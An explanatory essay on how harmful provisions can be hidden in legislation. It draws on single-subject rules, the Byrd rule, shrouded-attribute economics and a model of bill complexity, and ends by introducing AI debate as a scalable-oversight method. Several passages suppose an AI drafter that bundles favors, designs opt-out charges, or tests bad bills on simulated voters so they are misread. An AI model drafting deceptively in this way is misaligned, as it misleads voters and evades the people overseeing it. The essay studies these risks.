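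Such a rule would probably catch the football ground lease, since water and football look like two subjects. But the drafter could make clause 750 about water by rewriting it to lease the operator the ground for storing pipes, still for ninety-nine years. The bill's other harmful clauses would not need rewriting, because cutting off households, charging for meters and managing the reservoir all belong in a water law. Similarly, a court could have treated the 1999 amendment as part of a law on copyright, because much of the satellite act dealt with copyright too.

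The main objection to single-subject rules is that nobody can define "subject". A Pennsylvania court said in 1895 that any two subjects can be treated as one if viewed broadly enough, and a Michigan court later said that almost any statute could be split into several bills. Most courts have responded by deferring to the legislature. Briffault cites counts of two violations in 139 years in Maryland and five in 148 years in Minnesota, although courts have enforced the rule more often in recent decades.

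Researchers who studied judges' votes wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that a judge's political preferences matter more as enforcement becomes more aggressive. They explained that judges without a neutral principle to apply will fall back on something else, and did not accuse the judges of doing this deliberately.

Courts that enforce the single-subject rule can also strike down many provisions that nobody hid. Oklahoma's supreme court struck down an entire reform of civil lawsuits, and the dissent warned of a "chilling effect on the legislative process", according to the Federalist Society's *Citing Rule Against Log-Rolling, Oklahoma Supreme Court Overturns Comprehensive State Tort Reform*. In Illinois, a defendant escaped a gunrunning charge because the law behind it covered too many subjects.

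The rule can also block useful compromises, as Gilbert argues in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*. He distinguishes riders from logrolls, in which legislators trade votes so that each gets something. Suppose a library is worth 5 to district A and costs districts B and C 2 each, while a road is worth 5 to B and costs A and C 2 each. On its own, each project would lose two votes to one. In a single bill they pass two to one, because A and B each gain 3, though C loses 4.

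A rider, unlike a logroll, doesn't require legislators to trade votes. Suppose a bill is worth 4 to every district, and a committee chair from district A adds a clause that is worth 5 to A but leaves B and C each worse off by 2. B and C still gain 2 each from the package, so they vote for it, but both would have preferred the bill without the clause. Gilbert concludes that courts should permit logrolls, because they leave a majority of legislators better off, and strike down riders, because they leave a majority worse off.

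Gilbert's test would have courts consider whether each component of a bill would win a majority if legislators voted on it separately and kept their promises to one another. The pipe-storage version of the lease could fail this test even if it seemed closely connected with water. But a court would have to guess how the separate vote would have gone, and the AI moratorium shows how difficult that can be. In May a House committee refused to remove it, and in July all but one senator voted to remove it. Gilbert accepts that his test involves guesswork, but argues that courts already do worse without it.

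His defense of logrolling is also less persuasive when an AI system drafts a bill for a referendum. Voters, unlike legislators, cannot refuse a bargain or ask for better terms, so the drafter alone decides which provisions to combine. It could calculate which bundle of favors would win just 51 percent of the vote.

### A rule about money

Congress has no general single-subject rule, but the Senate has a narrower one, the Byrd rule, for budget reconciliation bills. These bills need only a simple majority, while most contested legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so legislators have an incentive to add policies that could not get 60 votes. Republicans used reconciliation to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Byrd rule keeps out matter that is extraneous to the budget. It also covers provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to their policy aims (Inside Global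 Tech, 2025). If a senator objects to a provision, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether it breaks the rule.

The House's AI moratorium looked vulnerable because telling states not to enforce their laws neither spends nor saves federal money. Representative Jay Obernolte argued in committee that the ban was needed to "safeguard" the $500 million that the same section provided for computer systems. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to qualify for additional federal broadband money. The parliamentarian decided that this version complied.

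The Byrd rule therefore left senators to remove the clause themselves. It softened the clause, because a state could now keep its laws by giving up the money, but it also made the clause harder to understand. The Markup described the Senate version as applying to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from opponents of the clause, gave the amount at risk as $42 billion.

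Any test of relevance could make bills harder to review. To pass the test, a drafter may connect an unrelated clause to the rest of the bill with a condition, a cross-reference or a payment, each of which gives reviewers more to work out. An AI drafter could try a hundred such connections in an afternoon and keep the one the parliamentarian is most likely to allow.

### Waiting periods and the courts

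Some nineteenth-century state constitutions required a bill to "age" for a number of days before the vote. Under a similar rule in the US House today, members should have 72 hours to examine a bill's text, but a majority can waive the rule when it sets the terms of debate. It is most likely to do so for urgent bills, which are also the bills on which a rider is most likely to pass.

A waiting period can catch a clause added at the last minute, as long as somebody is looking for it. One person could just about read the Water Services Bill in three days, since it takes about 33 hours, but a bill ten times as long would take 333. A fixed wait is therefore less effective against an AI drafter that can make a bill any length, unless many people share the reading or the wait grows with the bill. Readers can also overlook a clause during the wait because it looks dull. In 1999, plenty of people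 could have read the words "technical amendments" and moved on.

If a provision gets past these checks, a court may still interpret it narrowly. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), industry groups argued, partly from the word "requisite" in the Clean Air Act, that the Environmental Protection Agency should consider costs when it set national air quality standards. The US Supreme Court held that such a modest word did not give the agency so large a power. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not change the fundamentals of a regulatory scheme through vague terms or minor provisions.

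This presumption could help when the harm depends on a broad reading of vague words. Suppose the Water Services Bill let the operator take "any steps needed for a reliable supply", and the operator claimed this allowed it to seize private wells. A court that reasoned as Scalia did could refuse to read the phrase that broadly.

The presumption that legislatures don't hide major changes in minor clauses is little help against clear text. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), employers argued that Congress would have said so if its 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protected gay and transgender workers. The Supreme Court agreed that this protection was a major change, but found that it wasn't hidden in a minor clause, because the ban was a central part of the law and broadly worded. Minor clauses can also be clear. Clause 612, on cutting off households, is plainly worded, so a court would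 have no vague term to interpret. Even where the presumption applies, a court can use it only after someone sues, and by then the operator may already have taken the wells.

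## Why do hidden costs survive when rivals could expose them?

Opponents of the AI moratorium found it within days and publicized it because they wanted it removed. Yet hotels, banks and printer makers have hidden charges from customers for years, even though many competitors could have advertised the truth and seemingly stood to gain from doing so. Economists' explanation for this fits some hidden costs in legislation much better than others.

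### The hotel example

In their 2006 paper *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson asked why companies hide prices that they could reveal for almost nothing. Ink for a home printer can cost ten times as much as the printer, but in one survey only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought theirs. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

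Their main example is a hypothetical hotel. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but once they arrive they spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes Hilton's total revenue per guest down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80 and makes up the other $20 on extras.

A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room and nothing for extras, and it warns Hilton's guests about the $20 in extras there. Suppose the advertisement is free and every guest understands it. A guest who knows about the extras can avoid them by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi instead of parking a car, an inconvenience equivalent to paying $10. Hilton then costs her $90, including the inconvenience, while Transparent costs $100, so she stays with Hilton.

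Transparent has therefore gained no customers by telling the truth. Hilton would not want to tell guests the truth either, because an informed guest pays $80 for a room that costs Hilton $100. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching a customer about a hidden cost makes her less profitable, so no company wants to do it.

They found the same pattern in a credit card offer. Chase charged no interest on balances transferred from another card, but the fine print let Chase apply customers' payments to that balance first. Anyone who also shopped with the card could run up interest on the new purchases until the transferred balance was paid off. A customer who understood the rule could transfer a balance, buy nothing with the card, and borrow for free.

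### How many people have to be unaware

In the full model, a share α of consumers are myopic, meaning they ignore the add-on unless somebody points it out. The rest are informed and expect a high price even when a company hides it. A company can charge at most P for the add-on, and an informed consumer can avoid it with effort that costs her e, which is less than P.

A company that hides the add-on price charges P, but only myopic consumers pay it, so it earns αP per customer on average. If it reveals the price, it can charge no more than e, because informed customers would avoid anything dearer, but then everybody pays. Hiding is more profitable if αP > e, or

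α > e/P.

Gabaix and Laibson's main proposition is that when the share of myopic consumers is above e/P, an equilibrium exists in which every company hides the price and none gains by revealing it. In the hotel example e/P is 10/20, so this condition holds when more than half of guests are unaware of the extras.

In *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Sarver (2024) works through the example on both sides of this threshold. If 75 percent of guests are myopic, hotels earn an average of $15 a guest from extras and charge $85 for the room. Myopic guests pay $105 in total. Informed guests pay $85 and go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras. A rival would have to charge less than $95 to attract them, and would lose money.

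Hiding the price of extras no longer works if only 25 percent of guests are myopic. Extras then bring in $5 a guest, and Hilton charges $95 for the room. An informed guest's total cost at Hilton is $105. A rival can win her over by charging $95 for the room and openly asking $9 for the extras, a total of $104, and still make a profit of $4.

Companies can also lose their advantage as customers learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have had their accounts. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and companies invent new ways to hide charges.

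### A taxpayer cannot bring her own water

The curse of debiasing depends on informed customers being able to avoid the hidden cost, and a taxpayer usually cannot. A voter who learns that the new pipes come with a hidden charge of 50 a year has no equivalent of the hotel guest's taxi, so she votes no if the charge makes the bill a bad deal for her. The campaign against the bill doesn't need to profit from her, and her vote counts as much as anyone else's. Exposing hidden costs should therefore appeal more to a political opponent than to a rival hotel.

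Opponents have less to gain from exposing a hidden cost in an ordinary election, where they have their own plan to sell. Gabaix and Laibson note that companies will hide even an unavoidable charge if some customers would remain unaware of it after a rival advertised it. Suppose Hilton advertises a room for $80 and adds an unavoidable $20 charge, while a rival openly charges $100. An informed guest pays $100 at either hotel and has no reason to switch, while an uninformed guest still prefers the room that seems to cost $80. Similarly, a party that openly offers new pipes for 100 may lose to one that offers them for 80 and hides the other 20. In a referendum, opponents can attack the hidden charge without naming a price of their own.

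But if nobody exposes the hidden charge, voters in a referendum lose more than the hotel guests did. Competition between hotels returned the hidden $20 to guests through a cheaper room. Sarver also considers a hotel with no competitors, whose guests think a stay is worth $120. It charges $120 for the room and another $20 for extras, so each guest ends up $20 worse off than if she had stayed at home. A bill that competes only with existing law is more like this hotel, since its drafter doesn't need to compensate voters for what it hides.

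### When exposure still fails

Opponents may ignore a hidden cost because it is too small to change anyone's vote. A surcharge of 4 a year on each of 200,000 residents would bring the water operator 800,000 a year, but a campaign that can afford only one leaflet will probably use it for something else. The hotel example assumed that advertising was free, but political advertising is expensive, and Gabaix and Laibson point out that companies are even more likely to hide prices when revealing them is expensive.

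The people who gain from a hidden cost may also be better organized than those who pay it. *Transfers, Equality, and Policy*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, explains that politicians like measures that give a few people a lot and cost many people a little each because the few care much more about the issue. A party that exposed the surcharge could expect the operator to support its opponents at the next election, while residents would hardly remember who had saved them 4 a year.

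Outsiders such as consumer magazines can expose hidden costs when rivals don't. Gabaix and Laibson expect them to help, but warn that nonprofit ones may lack money and commercial ones may have bad incentives. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively picking investments, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

A party may also keep quiet about a rival's hidden charges because its own bills contain similar ones. In the hotel model, a guest who learns about extras at one hotel starts to check for them everywhere. If the opposition teaches voters to look for hidden charges in the government's bill, voters may look for them in the opposition's next bill too.

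### Pensions that taxpayers don't understand

Sometimes both parties want the support of the people who benefit. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2014), in *Shrouded Costs of Government*, use this to explain why American states and cities pay their workers so much in pensions and other benefits. Pensions are harder to evaluate than wages. For instance, several states have published their employees' salaries online but not the pensions those employees were building up.

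In one model, two candidates compete by promising wages and pensions to public workers, and some voters never learn what the promises are. These voters correctly expect the pensions they will have to pay for, but they cannot reward the candidate who promised less because they do not know which one did. Workers who follow the subject through their union can reward the candidate who promised more, so candidates focus most on the people who would notice a change.

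The size of the effect depends on how much better informed the workers are. Let k_W and k_T be the shares of public workers and other taxpayers who know what pensions the candidates promise, and C_W and C_T what each group can spend in retirement. The model assumes that an extra dollar is worth 1/C to someone who spends C. A candidate raises pensions until the votes to be won from workers balance those to be lost from taxpayers, which happens when k_W/C_W = k_T/C_T, or

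C_W/C_T = k_W/k_T.

Suppose 80 percent of public workers know about the pension promises but only 40 percent of other taxpayers do. Retired public workers will then have twice as much to spend as other retired people. If 60 percent of other taxpayers know about wage promises, which are easier to follow, public workers will have only a third more to spend than other workers during their careers (80/60). These ratios come from the simplest version of the model, in which governments set no money aside for pensions.

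The workers would do better with higher wages and smaller pensions at the same total cost. Glaeser and Ponzetto cite a finding that teachers in Illinois turned down extra pension rights worth substantially more than the cash they would have had to give up. So hiding the cost wastes money as well as transferring it between groups.

Both candidates make the same promises in this model, so a taxpayer who wants smaller pensions has nobody to vote for. The model treats what each group knows as fixed, so it doesn't explain why neither candidate informs the taxpayers. A candidate who tried to inform them would presumably annoy the workers at once and have to hope that taxpayers listened.

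Some evidence suggests that publicity restrains pensions. Glaeser and Ponzetto compared two states that control local pensions centrally, Massachusetts and Ohio, with two that leave more to local governments, California and Pennsylvania. Central control seemed to make pensions modestly smaller, which they attribute partly to state politics getting more news coverage. Four states are too few to settle the question, and Glaeser and Ponzetto don't expect the result to hold everywhere. They also cite a study of San Diego, where house prices fell relative to the surrounding areas after the city announced that it had not funded its pensions, which implies that buyers had not already known.

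### Transfers disguised as projects

A politician can also hide a favor by making it look like something the public might need. Economists of the Chicago school argued that competition would lead politicians to pay special interests in the cheapest way available, while those of the Virginia school expected that poorly informed voters would let politicians use "sneaky" methods. *On The Form Of Transfers To Special Interests* (Coate and Morris, 1995) showed that politicians may choose a wasteful method when voters are uncertain about both a policy's effects and whose interests the politician serves.

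Suppose a mayor wants to give the water operator 10 million. If she writes it a check, everyone will know she is favoring the operator. So she has it build a treatment plant for 25 million, of which 10 million is profit. The city doesn't need the plant, so the other 15 million is wasted. But cities sometimes do need treatment plants, so voters cannot tell whether she is serving them or the operator. Gavazza and Lizzeri likewise find that an incumbent may prefer to pass money to a group through distorted public projects, because voters find it harder to work out what these cost.

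The mayor's opponent gains little by publicizing the 25 million, since voters already know about it. He would have to convince them that the plant is unnecessary while the operator's engineers said it was needed. This makes the plant harder to expose than a shrouded charge, which anyone who found it could announce.

### Do people react less to costs they don't see?

These models assume that people respond less to a cost when it is out of view. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested this in a California supermarket where, as in most American stores, shelf prices excluded sales tax. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags that showed the price with the 7.375 percent tax included. The tags covered about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants.

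Sales of these products fell by about 8 percent compared with other products in the same aisle and with two similar stores. A price rise of 7.375 percent would normally have cut their sales by about 12 percent, so shoppers had been allowing for some of the tax before the tags went up. Chetty and colleagues estimate that shoppers reacted to the tax only about a third as strongly as to the shelf price.

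The 750 new tags were unusual and may have put off some shoppers, so Chetty and colleagues also studied beer, using state tax changes between 1970 and 2003. American shops include excise tax in the shelf price of beer but add sales tax at the register. On average across their estimates, a 1 percent price increase caused by excise tax cut beer consumption by 0.84 percent, while the same increase caused by sales tax cut it by 0.03 percent. Sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, so drinkers have less reason to switch, but correcting for this raised the second figure only to 0.05 percent. The gap was still there after three years.

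Shoppers knew about the tax but didn't think about it while shopping. When Chetty and colleagues questioned 91 of the supermarket's customers, three-quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer knew whether seven of eight products were taxable. Once the tags came down, sales returned to their earlier level.

Each shopper loses little by overlooking a hidden cost. Chetty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $1,000 on a product and ignores a 10 percent tax on it may lose only about $5 by buying the wrong amount, on top of the tax itself. Voters may be careless about much larger sums because one vote rarely decides the result.

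Road tolls are closer to legislation, because a public authority often sets them. Chetty and colleagues cite the economist Amy Finkelstein, who also found that visibility matters in toll collection. A driver who pays electronically doesn't hand over cash at a booth, so she may notice the toll less. If so, the authority has less to fear from raising it.

The shoppers could state the tax correctly and still overlooked it, which suggests that exposing a cost once may not be enough. None of this evidence measures how people vote on a bill, but a voter who read about a charge three weeks before a referendum might similarly overlook it in the booth unless it appeared on the ballot paper.

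### A charge set by a formula

Suppose the summary of the Water Services Bill promises a charge of 60 a year. Schedule 7, at the back, raises the charge every year by 6 percent above inflation, so that in year t it is

60 × 1.06^(t − 1).

In today's money, the charge reaches 101 in the tenth year and 182 in the twentieth. It averages 110 over the twenty years, so a voter who values the new pipes at 100 a year would be better off without the bill. Anyone with a calculator could work this out in a few minutes and tell everyone else, so the later increases are a shrouded attribute even though the formula is public.

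This formula would be risky for the drafter because every household has to pay the charge and opponents could easily print "182 a year" on a leaflet. Splitting the cost into ten surcharges of 4 would make each one less interesting to opponents, but they could add them up and print a total of 40 instead.

A subtler drafter could bring back the curse of debiasing by giving informed people a way to avoid part of the charge. Suppose the operator needs 100 a year from each household, but the pipes are worth only 95 to each. Every voter who understood a bill with a flat charge of 100 would reject it. So the drafter sets the charge at 80 and adds a "service option" of 20, which a household pays unless it returns a form every January. A household would pay 10 to avoid the nuisance of the form.

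A voter who hasn't noticed the option expects to pay 80 for a benefit of 95 and votes yes, then pays 100 and loses 5 a year. A voter who has noticed it plans to return the form, so she expects to give up 90 in money and trouble, which is still less than the benefit, and she votes yes too. Telling voters about the option therefore does not turn them against the bill. If everyone returned the form, the operator would run short of money, but by then the bill would have passed.

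This leaves the people most likely to notice the charge with no selfish reason to complain. A columnist or the opposing campaign may still object on behalf of people who will miss the form.

A human lawyer could write the same clause, but an AI drafter could write hundreds of versions, with different forms, deadlines and exemptions, and estimate which of them opponents would find least worth attacking. If its developers trained it on whether bills passed, it might also arrive at such clauses without being asked. This is conjecture, since the evidence here comes from companies, politicians and shoppers, none of whom used an AI drafter. The system would also need far more votes to learn from than any city holds. Its developers could use simulated voters instead, but clauses that get past simulated voters might not get past real ones.

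Opponents could also use AI, for example to work out what Schedule 7 would cost each household. That would make large, unavoidable charges much harder to hide. It would help less with the service option, because in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example the $20 of extras stayed hidden even though disclosure was free.

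## Does a complex bill signal a harmful one?

A voter with no time to study the Water Services Bill can still see that it is long and hard to follow. She might treat this alone as a reason to vote no, assuming that anyone drafting a good bill would have made its merits easy to see.

### The case for suspicion

Economists call the formal version of this argument unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied it to a salesman, whose customers should assume that anything he withholds about his product is unfavorable. Suppose ten sellers have products worth 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and each can prove his product's value for free. If they all stay silent, buyers will pay the average, 55, so the five sellers whose products are worth 60 or more do better by proving it. Buyers then pay the silent sellers only 30, so those with products worth 40 and 50 prove it too. This continues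 until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by proving its value.

A voter could reason about obscure bills in the same way, but a referendum has no price that falls as voters grow more suspicious. If the average obscure bill is better than existing law, it makes sense for voters to pass them all, and the drafter of an excellent bill gains nothing by making it clear. Drafters could then exploit voters by writing worse bills. Predicting the outcome requires a model in which the drafter chooses both a bill's quality and its clarity.

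### A model of bills that voters can misread

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023) model proposals that somebody must accept or reject. They apply the model to financial products and to policies that need the support of the median voter, the one in the middle whose vote decides the result.

In the voting version, the drafter privately makes the bill good or bad, and also decides whether to simplify or complicate it. A good bill is worth w(G) to the voter, a bad one w(B), and existing law w0. The drafter receives v(G) or v(B) if the bill passes and nothing if it fails. The model assumes that

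w(G) > w0 > w(B) and v(B) > v(G) > 0.

The voter therefore wants to pass only good bills, while the drafter would rather pass a bad one, perhaps because of lobbying or ideology.

The voter reads the bill and forms a good or bad impression of it. Her impression is wrong with probability χ, which measures the bill's complexity:

χ = Pr(bad impression | good bill) = Pr(good impression | bad bill), where 0 ≤ χ ≤ 1/2.

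The voter misreads a bill with probability χ, so at χ = 0 she never misreads it, and at χ = 1/2 she does no better than a coin toss. The drafter can raise or lower χ but cannot set it exactly, because a subject such as water law is hard to follow whoever writes the bill. The voter can see how complex the bill is, but not whether the drafter or the subject made it complex.

Before seeing the bill, she believes it is good with probability μ. She updates this belief on the bill's complexity and her own impression, and votes yes if the result is at least

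ω = (w0 − w(B)) / (w(G) − w(B)).

For example, if a good bill would leave her 50 better off than existing law and a bad one 50 worse off, ω is 50/100, or 0.5.

### Good drafters who complicate and bad ones who simplify

Suppose this voter starts out 80 percent sure that the bill is good and learns nothing from its complexity, because all drafters make the same choice. She misreads simple bills 10 percent of the time and complex ones 30 percent of the time. If a simple bill gives her a bad impression, her confidence falls to 31 percent and she votes no. If a complex bill gives her a bad impression, her confidence falls only to 63 percent, because she trusts her reading less, and she still votes yes. The drafter of a good bill would lose her vote 10 percent of the time if the bill were simple, so the drafter makes it complex to keep her from relying on an impression that may be wrong.

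Suppose a voter is initially only 20 percent sure that a bill is good. A good impression raises her confidence to 69 percent if the bill is simple, but only to 37 percent if it is complex, so she rejects complex bills even when they make a good impression. The drafter of a bad bill therefore simplifies it, because she will approve it only if she reads it and mistakes it for a good one.

Complexity is a sign of a bad bill only between these extremes, where drafters simplify good bills because they want voters to rely on their own reading, and complicate bad ones.

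Voters' confidence also has to match what drafters actually write. If voters expected only good bills they would pass everything, and drafters would switch to bad ones. If voters expected very few good bills, a good one would have a much better chance of passing, and drafters would write more of them. In the equilibrium that Asriyan and colleagues study, drafters write some of each because both pay equally well:

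Pr(yes | good) × v(G) = Pr(yes | bad) × v(B).

The model also has an equilibrium in which voters reject every bill and drafters write only bad ones because nothing they write will pass.

For their graphs, Asriyan and colleagues set v(G) at 0.3, v(B) at 1 and ω at 0.5. They draw complexity from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at 0 and 0.5. The curve is centered on 0.2 if the drafter simplifies the bill and 0.3 if the drafter complicates it. With these numbers, the model gives about 56 percent good bills, which drafters simplify, and 44 percent bad bills, which they complicate. Voters pass 74 percent of the good bills and 22 percent of the bad ones.

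A voter who knew nothing about a bill except its complexity would then give the simplest possible bill a 70 percent chance of being good and the most complex a 41 percent chance. She would be right to reject the most complex bill, because 41 percent is below her 50 percent standard, though she would often be rejecting a good one.

A voter could be sure that a complex bill is harmful only if nobody could misread a simplified one. The drafter of a good bill could then guarantee that it passed by simplifying it, so the drafter would complicate it only if complicated bills always passed too. But if they always passed, drafters would write bad bills and complicate them, and voters would stop passing them. Asriyan and colleagues show that in this special case drafters write only good bills and simplify them all, and voters pass every one. The argument for suspecting complex bills therefore holds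 fully when simple language reveals a bill's quality perfectly, which is hard to achieve in a law about water.

### Urgent problems and rival drafters

Voters who badly need a change get worse bills and more complex ones. In the model, their need does not alter how often good and bad bills pass. Instead, drafters write more bad bills until voters are as wary as before. The odds that a bill is good are proportional to ω/(1 − ω), and with the numbers above,

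μ/(1 − μ) ≈ 1.27 × ω/(1 − ω).

Suppose the city's pipes start bursting, which makes existing law 30 worse for the voter. A good bill would now leave her 80 better off and a bad one only 20 worse off, so ω falls to 0.2. The share of bills that are good drops from 56 to 24 percent, and the share of bills that drafters complicate rises from 44 to 76 percent. Her average gain from the referendum falls from about 16 to 11, even though both kinds of bill now compare better with existing law.

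Competition has the opposite effect because it gives voters a better alternative if they reject a bill. Asriyan and colleagues consider a person who may find another designer with a new proposal after rejecting the first. If a no vote led to a bill from a new drafter three times in four, the share of good bills in the example would rise from 56 to about 83 percent. Drafters would complicate only 17 percent of bills, and the voter's average gain would rise from 16 to about 39.

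Most earlier models of obfuscation gave the opposite result. In them, companies make prices confusing so that customers find it harder to compare them with a rival's, and companies have more reason to do this when competition increases. Asriyan and colleagues leave out comparison. Their voter considers one proposal at a time, and complexity affects only how well she understands it. A city that put two AI-drafted water bills on the same ballot could therefore get either result, depending on whether voters judged each bill separately or tried to compare the charges line by line.

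The new drafter also has to be a real rival. A company loses little when voters reject its system's bill if the same system writes the next one. Systems from two different companies might also write much the same bill if they learned from similar data and similar voters.

### Why trust can bring complexity

Drafters write better bills when their interests are closer to the voter's, but once those interests are close enough, they also complicate more bills. In the example, raising the drafter's reward for a good bill from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the share of good bills from 56 to 67 percent. Drafters still complicate only the bad ones, so fewer bills are complex. At a reward of 0.75, 80 percent of bills are good, but drafters complicate every bill because voters trust them enough to pass most complex bills even after a bad impression.

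Once the reward passes about 0.5, drafters of good bills start complicating them, and voters can no longer learn anything from complexity. Bad bills then pass more easily, and the share of good bills drops from about 70 to 63 percent before rising again.

Adding honest drafters can also leave the average quality of bills unchanged. Suppose 100 drafters write one bill each, and 30 of them always write good bills because they want what the voter wants, but she cannot identify them. If the other 70 still wrote good bills 56 percent of the time, she would trust bills more, and the 70 would gain by writing more bad ones. They do so until only 26 of their bills are good. Together with the 30 from honest drafters, that makes 56 good bills in 100, the same as before. Average quality starts to improve only when honest drafters exceed 56 percent of the total, at which point the others write only bad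 bills.

Evidence for the link between trust and complexity is thin. Asriyan and colleagues cite a finding that American brokers with a legal duty to serve their clients' interests recommend better products, but nobody had tested whether those products were also more complex. They also cite legal scholars who argue that Congress writes simpler bills in areas where public opinion is low, such as financial services, and leaves the rules to federal agencies. This fits the model, but it also shows that a short bill can postpone complexity rather than remove it. Clause 14 of the Water Services Bill is also short because it leaves the price of a meter to the operator's tariff.

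### Laws in Italy

The fullest evidence on complexity and poor lawmaking comes from Italy. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016, about 100 million words. Italian politics was stable until the end of the Cold War broke up the old party system. The average parliamentary career then fell from 11.5 years to 6.5.

In a theory developed by Michelacci and three other economists, incompetent politicians pass useless reforms to look competent. The public learns that a reform is useless only if the bureaucracy implements it before the politician's term ends. Incompetent politicians are therefore less likely to be found out when terms are short or the bureaucracy is slow, and each new law slows the bureaucracy further by adding to its work. Michelacci told the American Economic Association that politicians pass laws to give the impression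 of fixing problems.

The laws changed much as this theory would suggest. Comparing parliaments elected from 1987 on with earlier ones, Gratton and colleagues found that:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words of new law per quarter | 261,000 | 475,000 |
| Pages per law | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| Characters per sentence | 198 | 241 |
| References to other laws per 1,000 words | 6.2 | 11.7 |

Germany also went through the end of the Cold War and joined the same European single market, but its politics stayed stable. German laws kept citing about 2.7 other laws per 1,000 words, so European legislation is less likely to have caused the change in Italy.

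Asriyan and colleagues suggest another explanation. Politicians who had little time and faced strong pressure for reform could pass worse and more complex laws, as could the drafter whose voters have burst pipes. The Italian figures fit both explanations. Laws also grew longer partly because governments that feared losing votes in parliament began to combine unrelated matters in one law.

Gratton and colleagues also estimated the competence of individual members of parliament from their earnings, adjusted for age and other characteristics. When a parliament ended early, less competent members introduced 18 percent more bills and passed 30 percent more laws. Their laws had longer sentences and more references, and scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on an overall measure of drafting quality.

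That is a small difference for a voter to rely on. If the scores follow a bell curve and she compares one law by a less competent member with one by a more competent member, the less competent member's law will be the worse-drafted one only about 55 percent of the time. The scores measure only how clearly a law is written, so although Gratton and colleagues show that less competent politicians write more convoluted laws, they don't show that convoluted laws do more harm.

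### A trusted AI drafter

Neither study involves AI, so we can only infer what they imply for an AI drafter. Suppose a city has used one AI system for ten years, and 80 percent of the bills it drafted have been good. Voters trust it about as much as they trust the drafters in the example with a reward of 0.75, where every bill is complicated. They would therefore not worry about a complicated bill from this system, and given its record they would be right.

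If the company then updates the system and it starts writing only bad bills, voters in the example who still had their old trust would pass 72 percent of them, compared with 22 percent from the less trusted drafters. The new bills would look like the old ones, because the old ones were complicated too. Voters would have to discover the change from the bills' effects, which could take years.

In the model, voters always know how often drafters write good bills, so their trust is never out of date. Real voters' trust can lag behind changes in how often drafters write good bills. Asriyan and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when complex products spread and investors trusted their advisers more, perhaps without justification.

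Training an AI drafter on votes could make its bills simpler or more complicated, depending on how much voters trusted it. If trusting voters sometimes rejected a clear bill because they had misread it, training would favor complicated bills. If voters were suspicious, it would favor simple ones. A city therefore could not safely conclude that its drafter's bills had improved just because they had become plainer.

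AI might also strengthen the case for suspicion. A drafter can excuse an obscure bill by saying its subject is difficult, but that excuse is weaker if an AI system can explain any subject plainly in seconds. In the middle range, where drafters complicate only bad bills, obscurity would then count more heavily against the drafter. This helps voters only if the AI's explanation is accurate, and voters who cannot follow the bill would struggle to check that.

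### How far the model fits a referendum

A real referendum has many voters, and their mistakes can cancel out. If 101 people each independently read the bill correctly with probability 0.6, the majority gets it right about 98 percent of the time. A large electorate of independent readers would therefore come close to the special case in which nobody misreads a simple bill. But voters read the same booklet and follow the same campaigns, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they all make the same mistake about clause 14, they are no better protected than a single voter.

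The voter in the model also draws careful conclusions from complexity, unlike the hotel guests who never thought about the price of parking. Swiss voters reject complex proposals somewhat more often, as she would in the first example. But they may do so only because they dislike what they cannot follow, in which case they might keep rejecting complex bills even from a drafter who deserved their trust.

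The model has only two kinds of bill, good and bad, which is a more serious limitation for hidden provisions. Suppose the pipes are worth 100 a year to a voter, the open charge is 50, and a hidden charge takes another 30. She gains 20, so the bill counts as good, and she would vote for it even if she understood every provision. But someone has taken 30 from her without her knowledge. A drafter who can choose the size of the hidden charge doesn't need to write a bad bill, and even a perfectly reliable sign of good bills would not reveal the charge.

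The model also limits how misleading a text can be. Because χ never exceeds 1/2, a bad bill leaves a good impression at most half the time, so the most a drafter can do is make reading it useless. But an AI drafter might test versions of a bad bill on simulated voters and keep one that most of them mistake for a good bill. A voter who studied that version would be more likely to judge it wrongly than one who tossed a coin, and the text might still look simple.

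## Can a harm be hidden in an argument whose every step looks sound?

Clause 230 of the Water Services Bill replaces yearly lead tests with five-yearly ones. The clause is plainly worded, but voters cannot check the safety case behind it, which runs to several hundred steps, so clearer wording would not help them judge the clause. Researchers in scalable oversight, who look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot check unaided, developed debate for situations like this, but they have also found that obfuscated arguments can defeat it.

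### Checking one step instead of a thousand

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, usually with a person as the judge. Suppose one system defends the safety case and another attacks it. The attacker objects that old pipes corrode faster than the safety case assumes. The defender cites a survey of corrosion, and the attacker replies that the survey covered only pipes laid since 1990. A judge who knows no chemistry can settle this by checking which pipes the survey covered.

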